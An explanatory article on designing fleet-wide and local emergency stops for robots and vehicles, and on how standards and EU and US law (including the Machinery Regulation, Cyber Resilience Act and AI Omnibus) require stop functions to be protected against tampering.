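A company with 200 warehouse robots will want a single command that stops them all, because if a faulty software update made every robot ignore its map, staff wouldn't have time to stop each one by hand. But an attacker who forged that command could also stop all 200 robots with one message. If each robot then needed two minutes for someone to check its surroundings and reset it, one person would take 6 hours and 40 minutes to restart the fleet. Driverless vehicles stopped this way on public roads would also block junctions and hold up ambulances.

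Local stops make sense because most emergencies are local. A worker trapped by one robot needs that robot, and perhaps its neighbours, to stop. A handset that reaches only the robots in its own aisle can do this, and if it is stolen, the damage is limited to that aisle. Location matters on railways too. The Polish ministry's *Zawiadomienie o sposobie załatwienia petycji* (2025) describes how GSM-R automatically directs a driver's call to the dispatcher responsible for the train's location.

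Fleet-wide commands can have stricter rules, such as approval by two people in the control room, but this delays the stop. If the second approval takes a minute, a robot at full speed travels 90 metres before it stops. A staged stop avoids most of that travel. One person can immediately order all the robots to slow to 0.3 metres per second, and they stop fully when a colleague confirms the order. In that minute each robot travels only 18 metres. If the order was false, the control room cancels it and the robots speed up again without 200 visits, provided that cancelling needs a stronger key than slowing down.

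Staging suits road vehicles even better, because they can leave the traffic lane during the slow phase. It works less well if the driving software is at fault, because the faulty software would have to find the hard shoulder. The company also needs an immediate stop for that case, and should accept that some vehicles will halt in bad places.

None of these central commands should replace the protective stop on each machine. The robot's own scanner and button have to work even when the control room is offline, the key has expired or the person authorised to stop the fleet is away. A site can test this one aisle at a time by disconnecting the robots there from the control room and checking that each still stops for a test object and when its own button is pressed.

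## What do standards and laws require?

Standards and laws determine which of these protections manufacturers and site owners must adopt. A standard is an agreed technical document that is voluntary until a law, regulator or contract makes it binding. Most standards for stop functions originally covered only accidents, and their committees later extended them to cover deliberate attacks.

### Process plants

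Under IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, engineers are to analyse security threats if they find during hazard analysis that malicious or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable. A team that never thought about attackers could skip the security analysis. The second edition of IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems (SISs) in the process industries, closed this gap by requiring a security risk assessment for every SIS.

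The assessment has to cover the devices, the threats to them, the possible consequences and any further protection needed, from design through maintenance. At the Saudi refinery, it would have had to include who could use the control workstation connected to the safety controllers.

The plant's owner is normally responsible for the assessment, and the functional-safety audits in IEC 61511 check it. Whether a public inspector also looks at it depends on national law. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk from attacks. It also covers only SISs, so a water utility whose high-level cut-out runs in an ordinary PLC may never carry out the assessment. The attackers in the 2026 US campaign altered this kind of logic.

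Under the IEC 62443 series, whose attacker grades appeared earlier, owners divide a plant into zones and choose a security level for each. Integrators, the firms that assemble equipment into a working system, must build to that level, and manufacturers must supply products capable of it. Private bodies certify products and development processes, but a certified controller is still exposed to tampering if the site leaves its key switch in the program position.

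### Machines and robots

Standards bodies first gave machine builders advice on security. ISO/TR 22100-4 explains how IT security can affect machine safety, and IEC TS 63074 covers attacks that could make a safety-related control system fail. ISO/TR 22100-4 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that an inspector could check.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity to the requirements for industrial robots, but only where it affects safety. Part 1 applies to manufacturers, who can secure a robot's controller, and Part 2 applies to integrators, who decide which network to connect it to. An integrator who follows the standard has to consider whether someone on that network could change a speed limit, but does not have to consider the theft of production data.

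The warehouse robot counts as a driverless industrial truck, so it falls under ISO 3691-4, not ISO 10218. The revision of ISO 10218 does not require anyone to upgrade robots already in use.

### Cars that have to stop themselves

In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a car manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after sale. A national approval authority inspects this system, then checks for each vehicle type that the manufacturer has identified the main risks, including those from suppliers, and tested its countermeasures. The manufacturer must also watch for attacks and report to the authority. It has to address threats such as a false brake command sent through the entertainment system, as in the Jeep demonstration.

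The required stop depends on the type of automation. Under UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, the car alerts the driver to take over when the system reaches its limits. If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, slowing to a standstill with its hazard lights on. Regulation 157 relies on Regulation 155 for protection against attack, so manufacturers must consider whether an intruder could block or trigger the manoeuvre.

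Both regulations work through the approval of new vehicle types. They place no duties on an owner who later modifies the software, and they do little for older cars.

### The EU's protection against corruption

For machines, the main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III, "Protection against corruption", gives manufacturers four main duties:

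- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Hardware that gives access to this software needs the same protection.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely.
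- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration.

Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. The machine must be able to log interventions and each version of the safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after the upload. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone gives the stop command, and a failed wireless link must not create a hazard.

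These rules would have applied to the flaw in MiR's older robots. A default password printed in manuals is hard to defend as adequate protection, and the robot would have had to record the loading of a manipulated safety program. But section 1.1.9 requires a record but not an alarm, so if nobody reads the record, the robot can keep driving without its protective stop.

Manufacturers must provide the log only when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and only to demonstrate conformity, so the clause gives an owner investigating a collision no right to see it. The clause also sets no requirement for where the log is stored, so a manufacturer may keep the only copy on the controller.

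Other sections address workers who bypass a stop. Guards and protective devices must not be easy to bypass, and designers must allow for foreseeable misuse. Where applicable, users must also be able to test the safety functions.

### Who checks the machine

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the assessment itself, declares that the machine complies and applies the CE marking. The European Union requires more for the product categories in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation.

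Part B of that annex includes devices that detect people and logic units that carry out safety functions, so it covers the warehouse robot's laser scanner and safety controller when their makers sell them separately. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards, or equivalent EU specifications, that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a *notified body*, an independent assessor designated by a member state.

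A notified body must always assess the items listed in Part A, which include safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The warehouse robot as a whole is not listed, so its manufacturer can normally declare conformity without a notified body. If the robot used such a learning system to recognise people and stop for them, a notified body would have to assess that system, but not the rest of the robot.

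Once the EU publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal, the standard counts as harmonised for this purpose, and products that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. At the end of April 2026, the Commission had not yet published its first decision citing standards under the new law, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the EU's machinery experts. The consultancy IBF Solutions describes a new standard, EN 50742, as the first framework for protecting machines against safety-related manipulation. The standard addresses both section 1.1.9 and section 1.2.1, but following it creates the presumption only after the EU cites it.

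### Old machines, altered machines and integrators

The Machinery Regulation applies when a machine is first sold or put into service in the EU. A warehouse operator does not have to add a five-year log to a robot bought in 2024, and dealers may keep selling stock that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027. Authorities can still act against an older product that presents a risk. The NIS2 Directive imposes general cybersecurity duties on operators in sectors such as energy and water, but it does not specify how a particular stop function must work.

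The Machinery Regulation mostly excludes cars, aircraft and trains. It also excludes the vessels of a chemical plant, because machinery must have at least one moving part, but it covers the pumps around them.

An owner who changes a machine may take on the manufacturer's duties. The European Union calls a change a *substantial modification* if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. If a warehouse makes its robots faster and has to add a second scanner to each safety controller, it has to assess the altered robots and declare that they comply.

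The definition fits tampering less well. A technician who shortens a protective field increases a risk, but may argue that the change required no new protective device. National workplace-safety law would have to deal with that case. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt from the manufacturer's duties.

Integrators have clearer obligations. A group of machines arranged to work as a whole itself counts as machinery, so a firm that combines a robot arm, a conveyor and a fence is the manufacturer of the resulting cell. The cell's emergency stop must also halt the conveyor if letting it run would be dangerous. A contractor who only services the safety controller has no such duties unless the work amounts to a substantial modification.

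### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Machines with AI safety functions were due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this by moving machinery to the part of the AI Act that leaves detailed requirements to sector laws. It is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The official text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

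The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

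Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI safety functions in machines will have no equivalent AI-specific rules until then. This is partly right, because the Machinery Regulation has no counterpart to the AI Act's rules on data governance. But from January 2027 it requires self-evolving or autonomous machines to stay within their defined task and movement space. They must also be able to record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must ensure that the data remain available for one year.

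The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in other regulated products until 2 August 2028. AI duties for machinery will therefore start later than those for other products only if the Commission misses its deadline.

The Omnibus left sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 and the starting date unchanged. A government note of 31 July 2026, published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, still gives that date as 20 January 2027.

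### The Cyber Resilience Act and the dispute over dates

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers products with digital elements, broadly hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers have to design them securely, deal with vulnerabilities and supply security updates during a support period. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but those the Act classes as important or critical face stricter checks. A networked warehouse robot will normally have to comply with both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Act excludes cars approved under the EU's vehicle rules.

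The two laws take effect in stages. Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) gives the dates for the Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms when reporting starts.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents |
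| 20 October 2026 | Machinery Regulation: member states must have rules on penalties |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation: general application, including protection against corruption |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties |
| By 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation: added requirements for high-risk AI |

The reporting duty also covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies. This makes it one of the few EU product rules that help owners of installed equipment, but it does not require those owners to install the fix.

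Manufacturers objected to the eleven-month gap between January and December 2027. In January 2026, the *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the European machine-tool association CECIMO and other industry groups, asked the Commission to postpone section 1.1.9 and the five-year log until 11 December 2027. It argued that the standards would not be ready until late 2026 and that companies would have to redesign and assess the same products twice, at high cost to small firms. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) adds that companies may interpret some requirements differently because those requirements have to fit with other new laws.

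ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed the delay. It feared that companies that had not prepared since the law was announced would not use the extra time either, and that buyers would later find it almost impossible to tell which machines had the protection. It added that the Cyber Resilience Act does not fully cover the machinery requirements.

Industry's complaint is fair, since manufacturers cannot design to standards that do not yet exist. But the request covered less than its title suggests. It did not include the requirement that control systems withstand foreseeable malicious attempts, so manufacturers would still have had to consider attackers from January 2027. They would have gained time mainly on the duties of protecting and recording changes, which make a manipulated safety program easier to find.

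### Advice and sector rules in the United States

The United States has no general rule like section 1.1.9 that manufacturers must meet before they sell an industrial machine. OSHA regulates employers and can act against those that leave workers exposed to a recognised serious hazard. Its process-safety rule requires plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards, but does not expressly require the analysis to include cyberattacks.

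Some sectors, including nuclear power and the high-voltage electricity grid, have binding cybersecurity rules. Larger water systems must assess the risks to their computers and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so, but the law does not require them to disconnect a controller or lock away its key. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety regulator's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The regulator can require a recall for a safety defect, so it can use most of its power only after someone has found the problem.

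Advisories cover much of what standards and laws leave out, and agencies can update them within months. An EU standard takes years to write and would not have applied to the PLCs that attackers altered in 2026, because those PLCs were already installed. However, advisories are voluntary, and some owners left the flaw that TRITON exploited unfixed for years.

As a result, a badly protected robot from 2024 can stay in service in the EU, while in the United States a manufacturer can still sell a new one unless a customer or a sector regulator objects. Buyers can close part of either gap by writing the requirements of section 1.1.9 into their purchase contracts.

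### Does certification delay security fixes?

Critics of certification argue that it discourages design changes. Changing a certified safety controller can require new tests, new documents and another assessment, so manufacturers have a reason to postpone small security fixes and combine them in a later release. Attackers can exploit the flaws in the meantime.

Fixes for the Universal Robots arms and the Tricon controllers were slow, but neither case shows that certification caused the delay, since finding a flaw, writing a fix and testing it take time under any rules.

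An untested fix can break the stop it is meant to protect. Van der Zwaan (2026) points to the compiler, the program that turns an engineer's code into instructions for the processor. Its optimisations can alter calculations or the path a program takes, in ways that are not visible in the application itself. A stop function could therefore change even though nobody edited its code. Van der Zwaan works for Solid Sands, which sells compiler tests, so he has an interest in more testing, but compilers can have this effect.

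A security update can also delay a stop, for example by making the safety controller check every message more thoroughly before it responds.

Skipping the test is therefore a poor way to deal with slow certification. Manufacturers can reduce the delay by keeping the software that handles network messages separate from the stop logic, on its own processor if possible. They can then fix the network software without rebuilding the stop logic, provided they can show that the two do not interfere. Automated tests of every stop function also help, because repeating them after each change takes only hours.

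Under EU law, a change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned is not a substantial modification, so an owner who installs a planned security update does not become the manufacturer. If a notified body has approved the design, the manufacturer must still tell it about changes that may affect conformity. If the two agreed in advance which kinds of fix need a full reassessment, this step would be shorter and the check would remain.
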